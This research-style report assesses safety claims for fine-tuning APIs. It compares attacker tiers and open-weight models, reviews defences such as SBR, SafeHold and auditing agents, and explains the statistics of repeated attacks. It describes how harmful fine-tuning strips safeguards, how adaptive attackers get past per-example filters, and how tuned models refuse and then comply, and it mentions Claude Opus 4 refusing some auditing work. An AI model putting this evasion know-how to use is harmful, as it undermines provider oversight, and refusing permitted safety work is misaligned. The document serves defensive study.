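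Leaving states out now looks doubtful for biology. Anthropic wrote in September that tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For today's models, it says "we cannot make that same assurance". Opus 4 was the first model released under ASL-3, so the reason for excluding states seems to have been sound at first and to have weakened as the models improved. A provider that used the 2025 wording for a 2026 model would be relying on a reason Anthropic no longer fully accepts.

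### The case for leaving states out

The simplest argument for leaving states out is that a promise to resist them would be false or at least unsupported. A Tier 4 attacker may have someone inside the company, and the SL5 standard treats reliable screening of a sophisticated adversary's data as an open problem. A provider also can't hire a red team that resembles RAND's strongest attacker, but it can at least test a claim that omits states.

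A state may also have little reason to use the service, because it can download an open-weight model and train it in private. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and run copies that no one can monitor. When the institute tested recent open models on hacking tasks, safeguards hardly hindered the tests.

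Using a foreign company's service would also expose the state's secrets, because the training file would show the provider what the state's scientists were working on. Anthropic says it has already learned things from researchers' conversations with Claude that even governments don't know. It noticed that one researcher in a national programme had told Claude to keep the identities of toxins vague in progress reports.

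Better-equipped attackers also get more out of open models. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more specialised chips for running it. Most people who download it can't run it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top on the index Mozilla used. A Tier 1 attacker can pay someone else to host a large open model, but retraining one is harder. The existence of open models is therefore a much better reason to leave out states than to leave out amateurs.

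### How far behind are open-weight models?

How much a state would gain from a hosted model depends on how good the open alternative is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of an open model and counts the days since a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The calculation excludes unreleased models, which is appropriate here because customers can't tune them.

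Other estimates of the general gap are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's estimate in September was 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Private questions are harder to train for, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that export controls and better defences against distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to nine months.

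A model can trail the leaders slightly overall but by much more in the domain that matters. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. But when the UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The open model GLM-5.2 had earlier trailed by four to seven months on AISI's own hacking tests, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

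Developers can also weaken an open model on purpose. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that this reduced the model's score on the company's own test to 81.0%, from 90.5% for a similar version without the change. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. If other developers did the same for biology, a hosted model could help a weapons programme much more than an open one with the same general score.

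Most tunable models are also behind the frontier, so comparing open models with the best closed models overstates what a fine-tuning API adds. The table uses Epoch AI's general index, on which the average gap between the best open and closed models this year was 8 points.

| Model | Who can train it | Score (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Existing customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 138 (135–143) |
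| o4-mini | Existing customers of Microsoft | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | Customers admitted to Microsoft's gated service | 150 (146–158) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone with the hardware (open weights since April) | 152 (148–159) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers | 156 (154–165) |

Kimi K2.6 is clearly ahead of GPT-4.1 and about level with GPT-5, so a state that wanted a capable model without safeguards would gain little in general ability by attacking OpenAI's service. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, scores higher than Kimi K2.6, but Moonshot has since released two stronger open models that have probably closed the gap. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash would need its own comparison. None of these scores measures skill with weapons.

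### The case against

States use hosted models even though they have alternatives. The Russian espionage operation is one example. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. These users probably wouldn't go to such trouble to reach Claude if open models served them just as well.

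Convenience may be part of the answer, since users of a hosted model don't need their own hardware. The platform that served virologists also sent their most sensitive requests to more permissive models, which suggests that those models were good enough for at least some of the work. These users were prompting Claude, not training it, so the evidence shows that states want American models but leaves open whether they would want a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

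They would probably want a tuned version of the strongest model on the market. Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then switched to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, specifically because it judged their safeguards weaker. Attackers with a choice look for the best combination of ability and weak protection. A provider might offer that combination if it opened its best model to tuning with checks that a state could pass.

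The claim that states have their own models also holds for very few of them. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that even China is always months behind on benchmarks of general ability. Most other governments have no comparable models and would depend on open ones like everyone else.

A small uplift for a state could also matter more than a large one for an amateur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tuned model raises a state programme's chance of making a weapon that could kill 100,000 people from 50% to 52%. Suppose it also raises the chance that each of 100 amateurs makes a weapon that could kill 100 people from 0.1% to 1.1%. If all of them used what they made, the model would add 2,000 expected deaths through the state and 100 through the amateurs, although each amateur's chance rose elevenfold. States are also much more likely to be deterred from using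 a weapon, which could easily reverse the result. But the fact that states could make a weapon anyway isn't enough reason to leave them out without some estimate of how much faster or better they could do it with the model.

Finally, people working for a state may look like ordinary customers. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could sincerely describe their training data as vaccine research. A provider whose security claim excludes states would have no way of knowing that the claim excludes this customer.

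### When leaving states out is honest

A provider can honestly leave Tier 4 out if it defines the tier by the attacker's means rather than nationality. A government employee with one account and a set of published instructions is a Tier 1 attacker, and a Tier 1 claim has to cover them. ASL-3 applies the same principle by keeping untargeted state attacks in scope. "We exclude state actors" would be a worse claim, because after any failure the provider could say the culprit might have worked for a government, and nobody could prove otherwise.

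The provider also has to give its actual reason for excluding an attacker. "We don't know how to stop such an attacker" is almost always true and needs little evidence. "Such an attacker would gain little from our service" is a claim about uplift. To support it, experts in each domain the claim covers have to compare the tuned model, with its safeguards removed, to a named open model. A provider that has only the first reason shouldn't hint at the second, because a reader would conclude that the excluded attackers don't matter.

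The comparison with open models needs a date. While the provider keeps offering the same model, open models will tend to catch up with it, which strengthens the reason for leaving states out. Once the provider offers a better model for tuning, the old comparison no longer applies. GPT-4.1 would probably pass today on general ability. A tuned Claude Fable 5.2, if Anthropic ever offered one, would probably fail, because no open model had matched it by early December.

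A provider that leaves out states should not also leave out the attackers just below them without saying so. Alibaba isn't a state, but a company that can run thousands of accounts is well beyond any attacker a Tier 2 test represents. If the provider has tested only up to Tier 2, its claim should end there, and it should say that organised groups are excluded too. Anthropic's estimate that about ten non-state groups are excluded lets a reader judge how narrow the exception is. An exclusion that covered every criminal group with $1 million would be far wider, and the provider should state it in the same sentence as the claim.

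## What do tests of the defences show?

Most published tests of fine-tuning defences use open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers can train those on their own machines. Far fewer use a commercial service. The evidence is fairly good for Tier 0, mixed for Tier 1 and discouraging for Tier 2. There is almost no evidence for Tiers 3 and 4.

### Accidental damage

In the 2023 experiment, harmless data weakened the safeguards of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, as well as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* that harmless data did less damage than data chosen to cause it. They recommend warning customers, and give the example of a developer who tunes a model for a school app without realising that this has also removed its safety measures.

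Newer models have the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists cases ranging from a Llama 2 model trained on school maths to Llama 3.1 and Mistral models trained on general instructions. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how the damage grows as training continues. They trained three open models on either maths problems with worked solutions or plain-English questions paired with database queries. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered before training and after 20 passes through the data.

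| Model | Before | After maths data | After database data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 42.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 31.6% | 52.8% |

Twenty passes is probably more than most customers run, but the Llama model had already reached 28.5% after five passes through the database data. The kind of data also mattered a great deal, and a customer could not easily have guessed why.

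Zhang and colleagues explain the damage geometrically. In their account, the weight changes that keep a model safe lie along a few directions, and learning a new task often pushes the weights the other way. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers dispute this explanation, because other work found that changes affecting safety can't be separated so neatly from those affecting ability.

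A provider might hope to prevent accidents by removing the few harmless examples that cause most of the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tested a similar approach. The researchers ranked harmless examples by how strongly training on them conflicted with the model's safety training, then trained on the 100 with the least conflict. These did less damage than 100 random examples, but the resulting models still answered more than 52% of harmful requests, so better data selection helps but is not nearly enough. Results on hosted services may be better or worse, because the paper covers training that changes all of a model's weights, while Google, for example, trains only a small adapter.

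Specialising a model doesn't always make it less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical model had a lower rate of safety violations in seven of the 14 pairs. The average difference was 3.4 percentage points in favour of the medical models, which could easily be chance. Results varied even within the MedGemma family, where the smaller model did worse than its counterpart and the larger one did better. Some developers of the medical models may have added their own safety training, which an ordinary customer tuning a model to sort insurance letters wouldn't think to do.

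There is much less evidence from hosted services. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) ran five harmless jobs through OpenAI's fine-tuning API as part of a larger experiment. One used data in Kashmiri, a language with few digital texts, and the tuned model occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't particularly helpful or coherent. This shows that harmless data can still accidentally weaken a model's refusals on a commercial service, but five jobs are too few to show how often. Providers could work that out from the tests they already run on tuned models.

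### Refusals can mislead

All of these percentages depend on what the researchers count as a failure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used two automatic judges to score the same tuned models, one for whether answers were harmful and the other for whether the model had complied with the request. Compliance scores were generally higher than harmfulness scores, because the models often gave a safe answer without refusing. A provider that counted every non-refusal as a failure would overstate how often its models give harmful answers.

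The opposite mistake, counting a harmful response as a refusal, is more dangerous. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 of the test requests, the model was at least 90% likely to begin by refusing. In 22 of those cases it began with a refusal and then produced harmful content, so a test that looked only for "I'm sorry" at the start would have passed all 22.

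A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so a fair test also needs harmless ones. The SafeTune software from Seth and colleagues averages refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests and separately reports how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. A provider could include both figures in an assurance claim, since customers care about both.

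### Anchoring the model during training

Because the provider runs the training code, it can change how the model learns as well as screen the data. In most tests of such defences, the attacker uploads harmful examples, sometimes mixed with harmless ones, and doesn't adapt to the defence. That is roughly a Tier 1 attacker, though a person following published instructions might well choose data that is less obviously harmful.

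*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, May 2026) presents a defence called Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). A language model processes text in layers, and the last layer produces a list of numbers called the final hidden state. The model compares this list with a stored list for each possible next token and gives the closest matches the highest scores. SBR protects the final hidden state because any change that fine-tuning makes in the earlier layers must pass through it to affect the answer.

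Before training, the provider feeds a few dangerous questions, the anchors, to the original model and records the final hidden state for each. During training, SBR adds a penalty if those states move:

> total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Training aims to minimise the total loss. In this loss, h₀(x) is the original final hidden state for anchor question x, h(x) is the current one, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The customer's data still determines the task loss, so the model can learn the task as long as it keeps responding to the anchors as it did before.

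Lu and colleagues tested SBR on Llama 3.1 8B with four tasks, including sorting news articles and solving maths problems. One in ten training examples was harmful. The model gave harmful answers to an average of 70.70% of the test questions after ordinary training, and 5.68% with SBR. The average usefulness score was 78.17 with SBR and 78.07 without it, and SBR added about 7% overhead to training.

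The researchers used eight anchors, but a single one worked almost as well. They think this is because the model represents harmful questions in similar ways. The average distance from an anchor was about 2.5 for other harmful questions and 6.8 for harmless ones, so holding the representation of one harmful question in place tends to hold the others too. The choice of layer was crucial, since the harmful score was still 55.9% when they applied the same penalty two layers earlier.

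### Why longer training matters

Lu and colleagues designed SBR after finding that earlier defences fail under persistent fine-tuning. With those defences, more than 30% of answers were harmful within ten passes through the data, and some defences failed after five. SBR remained effective for 50 passes.

Some defences try to keep the tuned model's weights close to the original's, on the theory that this should keep the model safe. In one experiment, the distance between the two sets of weights hardly changed between training steps 60 and 600, going from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%. A small distance from the original model is therefore poor evidence that a tuned model is safe.

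Zhang and colleagues also found that defences weakened with more training when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful examples with four existing defences. After five passes through the examples, the model answered between 4.6% and 25.4% of harmful requests, depending on the defence. After 20 passes, it answered between 26.4% and 64.7%. The best of the four defences, DeepAlign, gives extra protection to the first few words of a response. Lu and colleagues got a similar result for DeepAlign (25.1%) after 20 passes.

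The same four defences also reduced accidental damage. After 20 passes through the database data, the Llama model answered 25.0% of harmful requests with DeepAlign, compared with 45.0% without it. A provider could reasonably use a defence like this to protect Tier 0 customers even if it wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing the part of each training update that conflicts with the model's safety. They report that this defence restores nearly all of the original safety, even after long training. Lu and colleagues' experiments, however, suggest that a model can become harmful in too many ways for blocking a few directions to be enough. Settling this would require testing the two defences against each other.

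The broadest independent check is *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which applied six defences to four open models. It trained each defended model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, once at each of three learning rates (which set how much each step changes the model). All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on one of the four models.

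Zloczower and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the weights and can train for as long as they like. They tested only protections applied before a model's release. A fine-tuning API provider can limit how much a customer trains and keep its defence running throughout the job, so their results are too pessimistic for a hosted service with a strict limit. But Google lets customers tune a tuned model again, so a limit on each job wouldn't be enough. The provider would have to count all the training a model had received towards the limit, and test its defence with at least as much training as the limit allows.

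### Two defences from the autumn

The older defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested included Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe despite small disturbances to its internal signals. Booster simulates a harmful training step and teaches the model to resist it. In September 2026, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues combined the two in a hybrid that a provider applies once, before any customer trains the model (*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*).

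The hybrid scored 0.315 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer, compared with 0.411 for Vaccine and 0.401 for Booster. But its refusal rate fell from 100% before the harmful training to 20% afterwards, while Booster alone still refused 50% of the time. So the hybrid seemed to make the content somewhat milder without making the model refuse more often.

These numbers are a poor basis for a claim. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts, so one answer changes the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. When they repeated the hybrid run with the same settings, the refusal rate rose from 20% to 40%. They didn't include an undefended model for comparison, measure usefulness on a customer's task or test an adaptive attacker. They acknowledge all of these limits.

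Tian and colleagues published a more substantial test in November. Their defence, SafeHold, is meant for models that start to refuse and then comply anyway. During training, it adds two penalties to the customer's task loss, using eight dangerous prompts that the provider chose in advance. One penalty applies if the model's probabilities for the first word of its response drift from the original model's. The other applies if the model becomes less likely to produce a complete refusal, measured word by word.

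SafeHold was tested on five open models that can write code, using 300 training examples, all harmful. Without a defence, the tuned models complied with 95.08% of requests for malicious code on average. With SafeHold, they complied with 23.05%. They also solved 48.41% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, compared with 38.17% after undefended training, and refused only 2.73% of harmless requests.

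Both penalties were necessary. Compliance was 71.91% with only the first and 43.34% with only the second. The balance between them also mattered. On one model, halving the weight of the second penalty raised compliance from 34.75% to 69.65%, and doubling it raised compliance to 59.19%. The published weight was the best of the three on the same benchmarks used for the headline result, so SafeHold may do somewhat worse on a new model or dataset.

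Two other details make the results harder to interpret. The models already complied with 52.03% of the malicious requests before any training. After undefended harmful training, they refused 58.95% of harmless requests, even though they had just learned to comply with almost anything. This suggests that the training damaged them more generally, which would make it easy for defended models to look more useful by comparison.

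The table compares the three 2026 defences. The harmfulness scores come from different tests, so they can't rank the defences.

| Defence | Models | Harmful share of training data | Harmfulness without and with the defence | Usefulness without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBR (May) | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 70.70% and 5.68% | 78.07 and 78.17 (average over four tasks) |
| Hybrid (September) | Llama 2 7B | 100% | Not measured and 0.315 (moderation score) | Not measured |
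| SafeHold (November) | Five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters | 100% | 95.08% and 23.05% | 38.17% and 48.41% (programming test) |

Tian and colleagues also tested SBR and found that their models still complied with 73.06% of malicious requests on average, a very different result from the one SBR's designers had published. The two tests used different sets of models, different questions and different shares of harmful data, and Tian and colleagues used a learning rate 20 times higher. The change of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams used, still complied with 48.48% of requests in one of the three malicious sets.

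The two results could both be right, because SBR may work well when training is gentle and includes little harmful data, but badly when training is aggressive and uses only harmful data. A provider that wanted to rely on SBR would need to test it at every learning rate and share of harmful data that its service allows. The provider should also expect SafeHold's figures to get worse when other people test it, as happened with Vaccine, Booster and SBR.

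### An agent that audits the job

A provider can also try to detect harmful jobs and refuse to deploy the resulting models. The best public test of this is Egler and colleagues' study of their auditing agent, partly because they fine-tuned all their models (versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) through OpenAI's real service.

The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the training data, the original model and the tuned model. It can read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models and compare their answers, and run a set of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt those requests to follow up on anything suspicious in the data. It gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks any job that scores above a chosen threshold. The researchers wanted to use a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, but its safeguards made it refuse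 some of the work.

In the test, the agent audited eight models tuned with published attack methods and the five harmless ones, 20 times each. The table shows how often it detected the harmful models at three limits on the false positive rate.

| What the auditor could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
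| Data, both models and adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits of the data and both models, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate. The first row of the table is at least as important for judging existing services, because it tests a fixed set of questions, which is close to what OpenAI and Microsoft describe. At the same false positive rate, that method missed about four out of five harmful models. However, these figures are for eight attacks that had already got past OpenAI's checks, which might have stopped a cruder attacker.

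The 1% false positive rate is very uncertain because it represents one false alarm in 100 audits, 20 for each of the five harmless models. Allowing that one false alarm raised the detection rate with all tools from 6.2% to 56.2%, or from about 10 to 90 of the 160 harmful audits. Five datasets also can't represent the variety of a provider's customers. Before publishing a rate like this, a provider would need to test the agent on hundreds or thousands of real harmless jobs.

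Some of the false alarms were partly correct. For example, the agent detected that the Kashmiri model had become less safe, although nobody had intended this. This counts as a false positive for a claim about attackers, but for a claim about Tier 0, the agent did what the provider would want.

Egler and colleagues tried informally to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also say attackers could still frequently evade the agent. The 56.2% figure is for one audit, whereas a real attacker may be able to submit many jobs. The tests covered only supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't carry over to services where the customer writes a scoring rule. A newer model would probably audit better than Sonnet 4, which is more than a year old, but newer models could help attackers too.

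### Looking inside the tuned model

A provider can also examine the numbers that a model computes while it reads a request. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (August 2025) presents a detector, called an activation probe, that estimates how likely a request is to be harmful. The probe bases this estimate on a weighted sum of the numbers from one layer of the model at the request's last token.

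The researchers trained the probe on several tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger open model than those in the tests above. They tested it on a benchmark of harmless tuned models and models whose users disguise harmful requests. They left some kinds of disguise out of the probe's training to see whether it could detect new ones.

The probe was over 99% accurate on nearly every disguise, including one from a family it was not trained on (99.5%). Its lowest accuracy was 96.8%, on a new variant of a disguise it was trained on. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads only the text, caught almost none of the disguised requests. A separate Claude model, instructed to look for hidden messages, caught nearly all the requests in most disguises but only 45.8% of those in one disguise.

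These are very good numbers, and the probe needs little computing power. It also works while people are using the model, so it could catch a harmful request even if the tuned model had passed every earlier check. But it has to learn from relevant examples. A probe trained only on undisguised requests did poorly, and adding even one family of disguises to the training data improved it dramatically. An attack of a completely different kind could therefore defeat it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* acknowledges that it didn't test adaptive attackers and that its benchmark doesn't cover every kind of harm or disguise.

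*CANARY* (2026) gives another reason to look inside the model. It describes a detector that uses a model's internal numbers to find harmful training data, and compares it with a test of the model's answers. The answer-based test detected harmful medical advice only when it made up at least 7.5% of the training examples. Even then, only 13.3% of the answers to 30 test prompts were harmful. A provider that relies on sampling answers could therefore miss smaller amounts of harmful data, especially if it asks few questions. CANARY's detector did not react to harmless changes of style or to random text, which is a good sign that it would not wrongly flag honest customers.

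### Attackers who adapt

The most important result for Tier 2 is that any defence that judges training examples or requests one at a time has fundamental limits. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a paper by Davies, Winsor and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, showed this and confirmed it on OpenAI's fine-tuning API.

Many filters on training data check one example at a time, so a provider shouldn't claim that such a filter stops a skilled individual. Defences that consider a whole dataset, compare the tuned model with the original or follow an account over time might do so, but nobody has shown that they do. Egler and colleagues' agent, which examines the dataset and compares the two models, had a detection rate of 56.2% against published methods, so it would be rash to assume that such defences stop skilled individuals.

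Training-time defences have had at least one test of this kind. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called PATCHER and tests it against four categories of adaptive attack, including changes to the training settings and to the loss. The researchers found that training for longer on the same data became less effective against it. General instruction data seemed to weaken the defence more than maths data did. This is better than testing a single fixed attack, but the defence's own designers chose the variations in advance. Part of the test also covers an attacker with more control than an API customer, who usually can't change the loss.

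A proper Tier 2 test would give several skilled people that tier's full budget and the failure messages a real customer gets. They would attack the complete service, with the data filter, the training-time defence, the audit and the serving filters all switched on. None of the tests described here comes close. Most cover one defence on its own, so they can't show whether the combination is much stronger than its parts or whether the same attack gets past all of them.

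The gap is even wider for Tier 3. No test here included a team that pooled what it learned from many accounts, and none simulated a Tier 4 attacker.

### The evidence by tier

| Tier | Best evidence | Tested on | Adaptive attacker? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidental) | Harmless data raised the share of harmful requests answered from 1.5% to as much as 45.0% (Zhang and colleagues) | Small open models, plus five harmless jobs on OpenAI's service (Egler and colleagues) | Not applicable | How often it happens to real customers on today's hosted models |
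| 1 (known methods) | Auditing agent detected 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate (Egler and colleagues) | OpenAI's hosted service | Only informal attempts | Larger sets of harmless jobs, and reinforcement learning fine-tuning |
| 1 (known methods) | SafeHold cut compliance from 95.08% to 23.05% (Tian and colleagues) | Five small open models | No | Independent tests, larger models and hosted services |
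| 1 (known methods) | Activation probes were 96.8% to 100% accurate on one kind of attack (*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*) | One open model with 70 billion parameters | No | Other kinds of attack, and hosted services |
| 2 (skilled individual) | Checks on one sample at a time have fundamental limits (Davies and colleagues) | OpenAI's hosted service | Yes | Any test in which a complete service holds out against skilled people with a fixed budget |
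| 3 (organised group) | None | None | None | Teams with many accounts and shared results |
| 4 (state) | None | None | None | Attackers with insiders and strong models of their own |

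## How do test results become a number in a claim?

Most test results, such as the 56.2% detection rate of the auditing agent from Egler and colleagues, describe single attempts, but an assurance claim is about an attacker, who can keep submitting jobs. To turn a per-attempt result into a claim about an attacker, a provider needs simple arithmetic and several assumptions that are easy to get wrong.

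### Repeated attempts

Suppose a provider's checks catch each malicious job with probability d, and that one job's result has no effect on the next. The checks catch all n jobs with probability dⁿ, so the chance that at least one job gets through is:

> 1 − dⁿ

If the checks catch 99% of malicious jobs, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. At an illustrative $70 an attempt, 69 attempts cost $4,830, less than a sixth of a Tier 2 attacker's budget.

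Real jobs may cost more. Egler and colleagues paid OpenAI an average of $120 per job, so the table uses that price and keeps the illustrative 99%.

| Attacker | Budget | Jobs at $120 each | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | $1,000 | 8 | 8% |
| Tier 2 | $30,000 | 250 | 92% |
| Tier 3 | $1 million | 8,333 | Almost 100% |

Where failed jobs are free, as at Microsoft, a cap on the number of jobs limits attackers more dependably than their budget does. In the first section's example claim, each attacker is allowed 20 jobs and fewer than 1 in 20 attackers succeed. Under this formula, the checks would have to catch about 99.74% of malicious jobs for that claim to be true. If they caught 56.2%, as the auditing agent did, an attacker would have a 68% chance of success after only two jobs.

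### Why attempts aren't independent

An attacker whose method works on one job can use it on later jobs, and it will probably work again. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the outcomes of jobs as independent.

Suppose there are 100 possible methods, and the checks always catch 99 of them and never catch the last one. A test that tried each method once would give a detection rate of 99%. The attacker's chance of success within 69 jobs could still be almost anything:

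| What the attacker does | Chance of success within 69 jobs |
|---|---|
| Has an independent 1% chance each time, as in the formula | 50% |
| Picks one method at random and repeats it | 1% |
| Picks a different method at random each time | 69% |
| Uses the method that works, having read about it | 100% |

The last row covers a Tier 1 attacker with good published instructions. An adaptive attacker should do at least as well as someone who picks a new method each time, because a failure can show which similar methods to skip. The average rate of 99% is correct in every row, but it doesn't help predict how well an adaptive attacker will do.

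The auditing agent's average detection rate doesn't show differences of this kind. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight attack methods at least some of the time, but some less often than others. An attacker who knew the detection rates would choose the method with the lowest rate, so a provider should publish that rate along with the average.

Harmful requests also differ in how well a model resists them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, studied attackers who keep trying a request until the model answers. They give each request its own chance of success per attempt, and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the expected share of requests that have succeeded is approximately:

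> 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The important part is N^(−α). When α is small, many requests almost never succeed, and extra attempts help less and less.

The next table compares this with the simple formula, using α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation. These values give an average chance of 9.1% per attempt. The last column uses the exact version of their formula because the approximation is poor for small N.

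| Attempts per request | Succeeded, if every request has a 9.1% chance | Succeeded, if the chances vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 89% |

Someone who knew only the average would expect almost every request to succeed within 100 attempts, but about a quarter would still be failing. The simple formula is too pessimistic about the provider's security here, though it was too optimistic for the published method.

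Feng and colleagues used results from 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the 15th. A provider that tested only first attempts might therefore prepare for the wrong attack. But these attacks used prompts, and a training job is much slower and more expensive than a prompt, so a fine-tuning provider would probably have far fewer attempts to extrapolate from.

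Bans and patches help the provider by limiting how often an attacker can repeat an attack. If the provider closes an account after five caught jobs, a Tier 2 attacker with three accounts can fail at most 15 times. At 99% detection, this cuts the attacker's chance of success from 92% to 14%. But a job that gets through leads to neither a ban nor a patch until the provider notices the misuse some other way.

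A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring the effect of account bans separately from the main test. Testers in the main test keep their accounts, but the organisers tell them when they would have lost one and add a time penalty to their score. They base the size of the penalty on the results of a second team, which tries to get past the provider's identity checks. This seems sensible for fine-tuning as well, because a tester who spends most of their time opening accounts produces little evidence about the checks on training jobs.

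### What a clean test shows

If every attacker in a test fails, the provider can still put an upper limit on an attacker's chance of success. When each of n independent attackers has a chance p of success, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the provider can be 95% confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, the provider can claim "below 1%" if 300 attackers all fail, but only "below 10%" if 30 do.

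The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. A provider with 30 clean trials has no reason to think that 10% of attackers would succeed, but it has too little evidence to rule that out.

Drug companies face the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. Following regulatory requirements, they use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions apply to fine-tuning.

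A test's thoroughness depends partly on its grader. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged to be successful attacks. If a provider's grader missed real successes that often, 300 trials with no detected success would support a claim of "below 1.3%" rather than "below 1%".

The number of trials depends on what the claim is about. In a claim about attackers, each tester is one trial, however many jobs they submit. To support "fewer than 1 in 20 attackers" with 95% confidence, a provider needs 59 testers who all fail, each with the full $1,000, 20 jobs and five days. If one tester succeeds, the provider needs 93 testers in total, with no other successes. The 59 testers could submit 1,180 jobs between them. If three testers submitted that many jobs instead, the sample would still be three attackers,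 and even if all three failed, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of success would be 63%.

Trials that closely resemble each other are also worth less than their number suggests. Timm and colleagues, most of whose red team works at the research non-profit FAR.AI, built jailbreaks for chat models by combining known techniques. When they estimate the cost of an attack, they discount successful jailbreaks that share ingredients, so ten versions of one idea count as roughly one. For n equally important items with the same overlap ρ between every pair, their formula for the effective number becomes:

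> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

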